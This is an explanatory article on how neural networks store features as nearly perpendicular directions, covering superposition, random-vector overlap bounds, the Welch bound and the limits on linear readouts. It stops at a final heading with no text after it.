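# How neural networks encode information as directions in high-dimensional space

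## Activations as vectors, features as directions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in one list of numbers and produces another. Training automatically adjusts a very large number of internal constants, called weights, until the outputs are good. The lists that pass between the layers have no labels, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers in them represent.

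Researchers treat a layer's list of numbers as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Much of this research assumes that each property the network tracks, such as whether a text is in French, has its own direction in that space, and that the point moves along that direction when the property is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can also store more properties than a layer has numbers, which it called superposition, provided that the properties' directions can be slightly off perpendicular and that few of the properties occur at once.

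### Vectors, lengths and angles

The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector, h. If h has d entries, it lies in a d-dimensional space. We can draw these vectors when d = 2, and the arithmetic is the same when d = 10,000.

The vector h = (3, 4) is the arrow from the origin to the point 3 across and 4 up. By Pythagoras, its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both entries by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. A unit vector like this is the usual way to record a direction.

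The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The lengths here are 5 and about 2.24, so the cosine is 10 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89, and the angle is about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are perpendicular, or orthogonal. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. When both vectors have length 1, their dot product equals the cosine, which is the overlap of their directions.

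The dot product of h with a unit vector u measures how far h extends in the direction of u, and is called the projection of h onto u. For h = (3, 4) and u = (0.8, 0.6), the projection is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The entries of h are also projections, onto the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors could replace those two axes, for instance u and v = (−0.6, 0.8). Since h · v = −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4, h has the coordinates (4.8, 1.4) in the new system, and 4.8u + 1.4v gives back (3, 4). Its length is still 5. Rotating the axes like this is a change of basis that alters the coordinates but preserves all lengths, angles and overlaps.

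### Neurons and layers

A neuron in an artificial network has a list of weights r and a constant b, the bias. Given an activation vector h, it computes r · h + b and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With r = (0.8, 0.6), b = −1 and h = (3, 4), the neuron's output is 4.8 − 1 = 3.8. For h = (−3, 4), the sum is 0 − 1 = −1, so the output is 0. The neuron thus reads out how far h extends along r, and outputs zero below a threshold.

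A layer has many neurons, whose weight lists form the rows of a matrix W. The product Wh then lists the dot product of each neuron's weights with h. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes a layer as σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming vector and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. In this notation, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer.

The same multiplication can also be read as a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and multiply it by (3, 4). The dot product of each row with the input is one readout, and the two readouts form the output (10, 12). The columns give the same result, since 3 × (2, 0) + 4 × (1, 3) = (10, 12). In this second reading, each column is a direction, and each input number sets how much of one direction goes into the output.

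Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up an embedding, a vector of d numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through attention layers, which move information from one token's vector to another's, alternating with layers of ordinary neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the vector passed from layer to layer as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. At the end, an unembedding matrix reads the stream to produce a score for each possible next token.

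The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single neuron layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues inferred in that 2021 paper that space in the stream should be in very high demand. This argument from the architecture gives a reason for models to share dimensions, but it doesn't establish that trained models do, since many neurons may carry much the same information.

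### The additive model

The linear representation hypothesis now has a formula. If the network tracks N features, with values f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_N for a given input, then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

where wᵢ is the feature direction of feature i. A feature with the value zero contributes nothing. A feature with the value 2 adds twice its direction. The well-known arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", is an early instance of the pattern.

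The hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature values to the activation vector, to be linear. Computing a feature's value, such as whether a text is in French, may take many layers of nonlinear processing, and Elhage and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for real networks as an approximation, and elsewhere adds a leftover term for whatever the listed features do not cover.

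Any activation vector is a weighted sum of directions if we can choose the directions freely, since the neuron axes will do. The hypothesis therefore has content only when the values fᵢ are properties of the input that we can specify separately. There is no settled definition of which properties count as features. The 2022 paper considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any, and acknowledges that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be.

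### Two features in a plane

An example based on a diagram in the survey by Shi and colleagues separates two ideas that are easily confused. Let f₁ be how strongly a text is in French and f₂ be how much it is about cooking, and take a text with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.

If the features lie along the neuron axes, with w₁ = (1, 0) for French and w₂ = (0, 1) for cooking, the activation is (2, 1). The first neuron gives the French value and the second gives the cooking value, so anyone looking at the neurons one at a time would soon guess what each tracks.

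Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (0.707, 0.707) and w₂ = (−0.707, 0.707). The same text has the activation

2 × (0.707, 0.707) + 1 × (−0.707, 0.707) = (0.707, 2.121).

Neither entry of the activation matches either feature's value. The first neuron rises with French and falls with cooking, and the second rises with both. Both are polysemantic neurons, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features, so someone who inspected them one at a time would struggle to tell what they represent. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and the rotation has lost no information, so dot products recover both values exactly. The dot product of the activation with w₁ is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and with w₂ it is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.

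Then tilt the cooking direction towards the French one, to w₂ = (−0.141, 0.990). Its length is still 1, but its overlap with w₁ is now 0.6. The activation becomes (1.273, 2.404), and reading along w₁ gives

w₁ · h = f₁ (w₁ · w₁) + f₂ (w₁ · w₂) = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6.

The extra 0.6 is interference from the cooking feature. Interference is greater in the cooking measurement because the French value is larger. Reading along w₂ gives 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, while the true value is 1. A text with the same cooking value and no French would still give a French reading of 0.6.

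Overlap alone does not destroy information. With two features in two dimensions, we can recover the correct values by reading along directions other than the feature directions. The readout direction r₁ = (1.237, 0.177) is perpendicular to the tilted w₂, and r₁ · h = 2, the correct French value. However, r₁ has length 1.25, so it magnifies any random noise in the activation by a quarter.

With three features in a plane, a linear readout for French can cancel interference from one of the other two but generally not both, because no direction in a plane is perpendicular to two others unless those two lie on the same line. Levine considers five directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so when features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, reading along the first direction gives 1.31. Levine calls this excess modest, which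 is fair for neighbours. But directions two corners apart have an overlap of −0.81, so if features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, the reading for feature 1 drops to 0.19. The case for superposition in real networks depends on high-dimensional spaces having room for a great many directions with far smaller overlaps.

A rotation can create or remove polysemanticity because it changes how feature directions lie relative to the neuron axes. It doesn't affect superposition, which depends on how feature directions lie relative to each other. Shi and colleagues, following earlier work, say that features are in superposition when each overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single decoder (any procedure that estimates feature values from the activation) recovers all of them to a stated tolerance. The tilted pair meets this definition. More commonly, as in the 2022 paper, the term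 refers only to cases where N is greater than d. Overlap is then unavoidable because d dimensions hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Recovery matters under both definitions because a layer hasn't stored a set of features if they are too mixed together to be recovered.

In superposition, the number of features N exceeds the number of neurons d. Every feature must move at least one neuron, so some neuron must respond to more than one feature. But the rotation above can also produce a polysemantic neuron on its own, so showing superposition requires finding the feature directions and counting or measuring them.

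The claim that a rotation loses nothing holds only while no operation acts on the coordinates one by one, and ReLU acts on them this way. In the rotated arrangement, a text with the values (1, 2) has the activation (−0.707, 2.121), and a text with the values (0, 3) has the activation (−2.121, 2.121). ReLU turns both into (0, 2.121), so the two texts can no longer be told apart. A layer with such a function has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis: its neuron axes are special, which encourages features to line up with them during training but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream has no such axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so it is usually a mistake to ask what a single coordinate of the stream means.

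### Distributed representations and sparsity

The idea predates the current vocabulary. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each thing, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They also described the trade-off in the tilted example, writing that orthogonal patterns prevent interference completely but also prevent useful generalization. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, training a network to represent that chimpanzees like onions automatically makes it more likely to produce the same result for gorillas. Whether this effect is generalization or error depends on whether the two things are in fact alike.

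"Distributed" covers more than one kind of code, however. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes them using the example of four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs only eight. Olah calls this composition, where "red" and "square" are separate features that combine freely. Four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, enough to give every combination its own, and this is superposition at its most extreme. It saves neurons, but a linear readout can no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes, and two objects at once become hard to represent. Olah considers a code that is merely rotated to be distributed only in a trivial sense, since rotation doesn't change the geometry.

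Composition and superposition trade off because both use the same activation space. If every combination of features can occur, each feature needs its own dimension, but if most combinations never occur, the network can represent something else with the unused patterns. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the N features are active on any one input. Hinton and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of positions and the ranges overlap. Coarse coding can record the position of a single feature very accurately, but it works only if the features present at the same time are well spread out.

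In the 2022 toy models, sparsity is an explicit setting. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With N = 1,000 and S = 0.99, the number of features active at once, k, is about ten. Sparsity reduces how often overlaps cause errors, without changing the overlaps themselves. If cooking appears in one text in a hundred, the French readout in the tilted example is off in those texts and exact in the rest.

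### Present, readable, used

A researcher who reports a French direction in a language model may be making a weak or a strong claim. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. The lowest is that the feature is present, meaning that some decoder, however complicated, estimates the feature from the activation better than a guess that ignores the activation. This shows that the activation contains information about the feature, but is little evidence that a direction encodes it.

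A feature is readable if a stated kind of decoder can recover it with a stated accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always predicting the feature's mean. The score can depend heavily on the kind of decoder. For example, if two on-off features each lie along their own neuron axis, the activation determines whether exactly one of them is on, and two ReLU neurons can compute this. But when all four combinations are equally common, the best linear estimate is always one half, which has an R² of 0.

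A successful linear readout also does not prove that the network itself has the feature. In Olah's local code, which has one neuron for each coloured shape, a researcher can build a perfect detector of red by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, but the code has no "red" feature, only features for red circles, red squares and so on.

Showing that the network uses a feature requires a different experiment, because it is a causal claim. Levine illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …". If the dot product of some vector with the activation at the last word predicts that the subject is plural, that vector is a probe. If adding some vector to the activation makes "are" more likely relative to "is", that vector is a steering vector. These are separate findings, and the two vectors need not be the same. In the rotated example, suppose that the only neuron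 in the next layer has the weights w₂. A probe along w₁ would still recover the French value exactly, but raising that value from 2 to 200 would not change the neuron's output, because w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular.

Conversely, a later layer may depend on a feature without recovering its value to any given tolerance, for example when a rough yes or no is enough. Shi and colleagues count a feature as causally used only if removing it or adding more of it shifts the network's behaviour through the pathway that the claim names. The pathway requirement matters because a large enough push along almost any direction will change what a model does.

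## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

Five nearly perpendicular directions can't fit in a plane, but spaces with more dimensions have much more room. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of several well-known language models, two directions picked at random usually overlap by less than 0.02. A layer can therefore hold far more directions than it has dimensions if small overlaps are acceptable, but how many more depends heavily on how small the overlaps have to be.

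### Random directions

We can pick a random direction by flipping a coin for each of its d entries and writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so the vector has length 1. If u and v are two such vectors, their entries at each position multiply to 1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so the overlap u · v is the sum of d random steps of size 1/d.

The steps cancel on average, so the overlap has a mean of 0. Each step has a variance of 1/d², and the variances of independent steps add up, so the overlap has a variance of d × 1/d² = 1/d. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is therefore 1/√d. This is 0.58 for d = 3, 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. In the coin example, d = 100 corresponds to 100 flips, which typically give about ten more heads than tails or ten more tails than heads, and 10/100 is 0.1.

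Overlaps between directions drawn evenly from the whole sphere have the same mean and standard deviation as overlaps between coin-flip vectors, which point only towards the corners of a cube. If we rotate the axes so that u is (1, 0, …, 0), the overlap is the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d.

Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors in a Few Specific Large Dimensions*, describes the same fact as a property of spheres. Whichever point we choose as the pole of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, where directions are perpendicular to the pole. In three dimensions the overlap of two random directions is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so only one pair in ten has an overlap within 0.1 of zero. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than three pairs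 in a billion fall outside that range. (Luisto gives 1/√d as the expected cosine of two random vectors, but it is the typical size of the cosine, whose mean is zero.)

At the start of training, a network's weights are random numbers, so its neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. In *Why Neural Networks Work*, Mukherjee and Huberman (2022) model a layer this way, but note that the weights are independent random draws only until training begins.

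### From one pair to many

In a collection of nearly perpendicular directions, the overlap between every pair must stay within the tolerance ε. Each random direction we add creates more pairs that could exceed it. To find how many directions fit, we first bound the probability that a given pair exceeds ε, then the probability that any pair does.

For the first step, let S be the sum of d random signs, each +1 or −1, so that the overlap is S/d. We want the chance that S is at least dε. For any positive number t, this happens exactly when e^(tS) is at least e^(tdε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability no greater than its mean divided by that level. The mean of e^(tS) is a product of d identical factors, (e^t + e^(−t))/2, and each factor is at most e^(t²/2). The chance is therefore at most

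exp(dt²/2 − tdε).

The bound is smallest at t = ε, where it equals exp(−dε²/2). An overlap below −ε is as likely as one above ε, so the probability that a pair's overlap exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). The same bound holds for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere.

The second step uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is less than N²/2. The chance that some pair fails is then less than

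N²/2 × 2 exp(−dε²/2) = N² exp(−dε²/2).

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. If N directions are drawn at random in d dimensions, the probability that some pair has an overlap larger than ε in absolute value is less than N² exp(−dε²/2). This bound is at most 1 when N is no larger than exp(dε²/4). For any such N, a random draw has some chance of keeping every overlap within ε, so a set of N directions that does this must exist. With a tenth of the maximum N, a random draw succeeds more than 99% of the time. For ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the maximum is about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number of dimensions.

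We can guarantee many more directions by choosing each one to be nearly perpendicular to those already chosen. Each direction in the collection rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of all possible directions, so we can always add another while the collection has fewer than exp(dε²/2)/2 members. This bound has twice the exponent of the previous one, and for ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096 it raises the guaranteed number of directions from 28,000 to about 390 million.

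### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Interpretability researchers often credit this count to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about compressing data. For any N points in a space of any dimension, and any tolerance δ between 0 and 1, if d is larger than 8 ln N / δ², some linear map carries the points into d dimensions and multiplies every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, about 7,000 dimensions are enough for Luisto's example of 10,000 images with a million pixels each, and about 13,000 would be enough for ten million images.

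To get nearly orthogonal directions from the lemma, apply it to N perpendicular unit vectors together with the origin. Before the map, each vector has a squared length of 1 and each pair is a squared distance of 2 apart. For any two vectors,

2 (u · v) = |u|² + |v|² − |u − v|².

After the map, the squared lengths are at most 1 + δ and the squared distance is at least 2 − 2δ, so the dot product is at most 2δ. By the same reasoning, it is at least −2δ. Keeping the overlap within ε therefore requires a δ of roughly ε/2. The lemma's condition becomes d > 32 ln N / ε², so N can reach about exp(dε²/32).

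The lemma gives exponentially many directions, but its exponent is one eighth of the exponent in the direct count. The loss is severe in spaces of moderate size. For 768 dimensions and overlaps of up to about a third, Luisto finds that the lemma guarantees only 13 directions, although the space has 768 perpendicular axes. The direct formula guarantees about 1.8 billion. The lemma is weaker here because it preserves the distances in an arbitrary set of points, which is harder than keeping some well-chosen vectors nearly perpendicular. Its usual proof has the same two steps, a bound for one random pair and a union bound over all pairs.

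*There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, a post on the blog Longest path search, similarly objects to the AI company Anthropic's claim that exp(n) almost orthogonal vectors fit in n dimensions, because the lemma doesn't obviously imply it. The claim also leaves the tolerance out of the exponent, where it matters a great deal. Levine includes it, giving the number as e raised to a constant multiple of ε²d, where ε is the tolerance and d is the dimension.

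### When the exponent is small

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has a residual stream of 12,288 dimensions. If we accept angles between 85 and 95 degrees, overlaps can be as large as 0.087, and the exponent dε²/4 is about 23.3. The formula then guarantees about 10¹⁰ directions, or about a million per dimension.

If only angles between 89 and 91 degrees are accepted, the tolerance falls by a factor of 5, to 0.0175, and the exponent by a factor of 25, to about 0.94. The formula then guarantees fewer than 3 directions, even though the space has 12,288 axes that are exactly perpendicular to each other. Picking directions one at a time guarantees only slightly more than 3.

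If the tolerance is measured in standard deviations of the overlap between two random directions, its square is dε². At 85 degrees, the tolerance is almost ten standard deviations, and a random pair essentially never exceeds it. At 89 degrees, it is less than two, and about one pair in twenty exceeds it. The number of directions grows exponentially, but this only helps once dε² is large. For ε = 0.1, the number of directions obtained by random choice overtakes the d perpendicular axes at about 3,200 dimensions, and for the 89-degree tolerance, at about 157,000.

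Popular accounts tend to leave out this condition. In *How might LLMs store facts*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Sanderson and Sun (2024) explain that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, and suggest that this might be why language models improve so well with size. The written version includes estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder, who calculates that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion vectors at 85 degrees, and probably more than 10¹⁷. The one-at-a-time argument supports this estimate, since it guarantees nearly 10²⁰ vectors. It also supports his estimate of probably more than 10¹⁶⁰ vectors for 116,000 dimensions, where it gives about 10¹⁹⁰.

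The LessWrong post *how much superposition is there* claims that ten trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions interfere far less than 100,000 concepts in 768, and the same check supports this. Random directions typically overlap by 0.011 in the larger space and 0.036 in the smaller. The largest overlap that must be allowed for all the concepts to fit as random directions is also about half as big, 0.12 against 0.24, even with a hundred million times as many concepts. Multiplying N by 100 adds only 4.6 to ln N, so a modest increase in d offsets it.

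Yoder also says that at 89 degrees the number of nearly perpendicular directions doesn't get interesting until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. That figure is about right for random directions but far too high for designed ones. In a small example from Luisto, in 768 dimensions, the vector whose entries all equal 1/√768 and the vector with the same entries in alternating signs are perpendicular to each other, and both overlap with every axis by less than 0.04.

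A larger design arranges 4,096 coordinates in a 64 × 64 grid. The arithmetic of a finite field with 64 elements defines 4,160 "lines" in the grid. Each line contains 64 points, and any two lines share at most one. Each line has 64 mutually perpendicular patterns, whose entries are 1/8 or −1/8 at the line's points and zero everywhere else. Patterns on different lines share at most one nonzero coordinate, so their overlap is at most 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, or 0.0156. This gives 4,160 × 64 = 266,240 directions in 4,096 dimensions, every pair of them within a degree of perpendicular. Three such blocks fit side by side in 12,288 dimensions and hold almost 800,000 directions, where the random formula guaranteed two. It is unclear whether training would produce such an orderly arrangement.

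### How small the overlaps can be

Some overlap is unavoidable once N exceeds d. Shi and colleagues state the minimum for unit vectors: if we square the overlap of every ordered pair of different directions and add the results, the total is at least N(N − d)/d.

The proof regroups a sum. Write wᵢₐ for entry a of direction i, and start with the squared overlaps of all pairs, including each direction with itself. Multiplying out the dot products and collecting terms by coordinate gives

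Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = Σₐᵦ (Σᵢ wᵢₐ wᵢᵦ)²,

where i and j run over the N directions and a and b over the d coordinates. Every term on the right is a square, so dropping the terms in which a and b differ can only lower the total. What remains is S₁² + … + S_d², where Sₐ is the sum of the squares of all the directions' entries on axis a. Since every direction has length 1, these d numbers add up to N. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to N/d, and it is then d × (N/d)² = N²/d. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, so subtracting those N ones leaves N²/d − N, which equals N(N − d)/d.

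For five directions in a plane, the minimum sum of squared overlaps is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it. Each direction in the pentagon has an overlap of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5, and the five together contribute 7.5.

There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average. Dividing the total by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound: the largest overlap is at least

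√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

For N = 32,000 and d = 4,096, the bound is 0.0146. The grid design nearly achieves this, since no two of its directions overlap by more than 0.0156. For a fixed d, the bound rises as N grows but never exceeds 1/√d, the typical overlap of random directions. When N is much larger than d, random directions are therefore close to the best possible on average, and a design can only reduce the largest overlaps.

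The Welch bound also rules out a result shown in the video version of the 3Blue1Brown lesson. In the video, an optimization program appeared to adjust 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions until every angle between them lay between 89 and 91 degrees. In the written version, Sanderson and Sun report a mistake in the code. Its cost function barely penalized a few pairs with dot products near 1 or −1, which were hard to see at the edges of the plot. The two also doubt that so many vectors can be that close to perpendicular in 100 dimensions. The bound for these numbers is 0.0995, so at least one pair must be more than 5 degrees from perpendicular.

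### A ceiling on the number of directions

Since the Welch bound never rises above 1/√d, it puts no limit on N for tolerances larger than that. Alon (2008), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, supplies one. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its rows span, and Alon bounds it from below for matrices whose diagonal entries are much larger than all the others. A table of the overlaps among N nearly orthogonal unit vectors is such a matrix, with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere, and its rank is at most d. The consequence is that, for ε between 1/√N and 1/2,

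d ≥ c ln N / (ε² ln(1/ε)),

where c is a fixed constant.

The argument relies on the fact that a power of a dot product is itself a dot product in a larger space. In the plane, if we replace each vector (x, y) with (x², √2xy, y²), the dot product of two new vectors is the square of the dot product of the original two. More generally, the k-th powers of the dot products among N unit vectors in d dimensions are the dot products among N unit vectors in D dimensions, where D is the number of ways to choose k items from d types with repetition allowed. Raising the dot products to a power leaves each vector's dot product with itself at 1 and shrinks those between different vectors.

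If k is large enough that εᵏ ≤ 1/√N, the squares of the new overlaps add up to less than N. By the total-overlap formula, they also add up to at least N²/D − N, so D must be at least N/2. For a given k, D depends only on d, so working out how large d must be gives the bound.

Random directions need about 4 ln N / ε² dimensions, so the two results differ by a constant factor and a factor of ln(1/ε), which is only about 2.3 at ε = 0.1. So at a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d, and no choice of directions can make it grow faster than exponentially.

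### The best-known packings

For most combinations of N and d, nobody knows the smallest achievable overlap. The problem resembles sphere packing, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* studies sets with a few more vectors than dimensions, N = d + k with k fixed and d large, and determines the best overlap for k = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23. For k = 1, the Welch bound is 1/d, and the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) attain it. This means 4,096 dimensions can hold 4,097 feature directions with an overlap of about 0.00024 between any two.

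Counting how many non-overlapping caps fit on the surface of a sphere gives an upper limit on the number of directions for any N, but in high dimensions that limit is far too high to be useful. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions this method allows about 10¹³⁴ directions for ε = 0.1. It allows about 10¹¹⁶ even for ε = 0, where the true maximum is 768.

Luisto therefore searched for good arrangements by computer. One method drew twice as many random vectors as needed and discarded those with the worst overlaps. Another projected perpendicular axes from a larger space into a smaller one. A third treated the vectors and their opposites as particles that repel each other, and moved them step by step to reduce the energy. The table compares the smallest maximum overlap found for 8,000 directions with the Welch bound and with the overlap at which the random formula guarantees 8,000 directions.

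| d | Welch bound | Best found by Luisto | Random guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.176 | 0.498 | none |
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.246 | 0.530 |
| 512 | 0.043 | 0.103 | 0.265 |
| 768 | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.216 |
| 1,024 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.187 |
| 2,048 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.132 |

The searches did better than the random guarantee in every dimension. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, they fitted more than ten directions per dimension with no overlap above 0.1. In 32 dimensions, some of the 8,000 directions were only 60 degrees apart, so a narrow layer has little to gain. Luisto warns that these results are not exact optima, and in some dimensions they are far from optimal. For example, the grid design with 32 × 32 coordinates fits 33,792 directions in 1,024 dimensions with no overlap above 0.031, less than half the maximum overlap the search reached with 8,000 directions.

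### Sums of directions

These counts concern pairs of directions, but an activation is a sum of several feature directions, so small overlaps can add up. At 85 degrees, twelve active features, each with a value of 1 and an overlap of 0.087 with an absent feature's direction, could together give the absent feature a reading of 1.04, as if it were present. The overlaps usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the typical error depends on how many features are active and how their values are distributed.

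Even widely spaced directions can fail to distinguish some inputs, as Shi and colleagues show with three directions in a plane. The directions are 120 degrees apart, which is as widely separated as three directions can be, but they add up to zero. An input with all three features at equal strength therefore produces the same activation as an input with none of them, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

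## Reading one feature while others are active

A later neuron that needs the value of one feature takes the dot product of the activation with a readout direction rᵢ. Since the activation is a sum of feature directions wⱼ scaled by their values fⱼ, the reading has two parts:

rᵢ · h = fᵢ (rᵢ · wᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (rᵢ · wⱼ).

The first part is the signal, which equals fᵢ if we scale rᵢ so that rᵢ · wᵢ = 1. The sum is the interference, with one term for each other active feature. The number of dimensions a layer needs depends on whether the interference must always be small or only usually, and on what the network may do with the reading afterwards.

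### Twenty active features among 100,000

Suppose N = 100,000 features have random unit directions, and an input activates k = 20 of them, each with the value 1. A matched readout reads each feature along its own direction, so rᵢ = wᵢ. In this example, a feature counts as active if its matched reading is above 0.5.

An inactive feature has no signal, so its reading is the sum of k = 20 random overlaps. Each overlap has a variance of 1/d, so the sum has a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of √(k/d). For d = 1,000 this is 0.14, which puts the threshold about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. A normal distribution exceeds that level about once in 5,000 draws. With nearly 100,000 inactive features, about 20 read as active by mistake, so about half of the features that read as active are actually inactive.

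For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the threshold is more than seven standard deviations away, so fewer than one input in ten million produces a false reading.

Missed features are much rarer than false ones. An active feature is missed only if interference from the other 19 lowers its reading by more than 0.5. At d = 1,000, the chance of this is about one in 7,000 for each active feature. Only the 20 active features can be missed, so about one input in 350 has a missed feature.

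Storing more features creates more chances for an error but doesn't increase the interference in each reading. With a million features instead of 100,000, keeping the number of false readings at 20 takes about 1,350 dimensions instead of 1,000. The number of active features, k, matters more. With 100,000 features and d = 1,000, doubling k to 40 raises the number of false readings from 20 to about 620.

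This calculation is older than the interpretability research that now uses it. In hyperdimensional computing, a field that Pentti Kanerva helped to establish, a sum of long random vectors stores a set of items. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer developed a theory of how many items such a sum can hold before readout fails.

### The worst set of active features

The errors above are typical when which features are active doesn't depend on their directions. Some sets of 20 active features cause much larger errors. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 20 that overlap most with a given feature's direction have positive overlaps averaging about 0.06. If those 20 features are active together while the given feature is absent, its reading is about 1.2, higher than a present feature would normally get.

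Random overlaps between feature directions partly cancel, so typical interference from k active features grows with √k. In the worst set of k features, the overlaps all add up, and the interference grows roughly with k. Since overlaps shrink only as 1/√d in d dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to keep the worst case below a fixed level grows roughly with k².

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove a theorem about this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is the additive model, and the second is linear accessibility, which means that a dot product recovers each feature's value. They then ask how many dimensions are needed for both claims to hold with every reading within ε of the true value, for every input with at most k active features and all values between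 −1 and 1.

The answer is that a number of dimensions of order k² log N is enough. The proof uses matched readouts and random directions. If every pair of directions has an overlap smaller than ε/k, then k active features can produce an interference of at most k × ε/k = ε. The count in the previous section shows that random directions can meet this condition once

d = 4k² ln N / ε².

The number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with d, but the constants matter at moderate sizes. For N = 100,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 74,000 dimensions, while 100,000 dimensions would be enough to make every feature direction perpendicular to the others and eliminate interference.

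### Why no linear readout avoids the k²

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better than random ones when N is larger than 5k³/ε². For a fixed ε, d must still be at least of order (k² / log k) × log(N/k).

The proof uses the table of dot products rᵢ · wⱼ, with a row for each readout and a column for each feature. The vectors have d entries, so the table's rank is at most d. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each readout has to recover its own feature when nothing else is active. Alon's theorem implies that a low-rank table with such a diagonal must also have some entry off the diagonal that isn't small. If d is too small, some readout responds to another feature by more than ε/k.

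An interference of ε/k from one such pair is harmless on its own, so a contradiction requires a readout that many features disturb at once. To find one, the proof applies Alon's theorem to every group of N/(4k + 1) features. Each group's part of the table also has a rank of at most d, so each group must contain an interfering pair.

We can draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines in a graph where every group of a given size contains at least one line. Here that number is at least 2kN. Each line comes from at least one large entry in the table, and the table has N rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries. At least k of these have the same sign. An input that activates those k features gives an interference of more than k × ε/k = ε, which breaks the requirement.

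### Feature directions may overlap if readouts compensate

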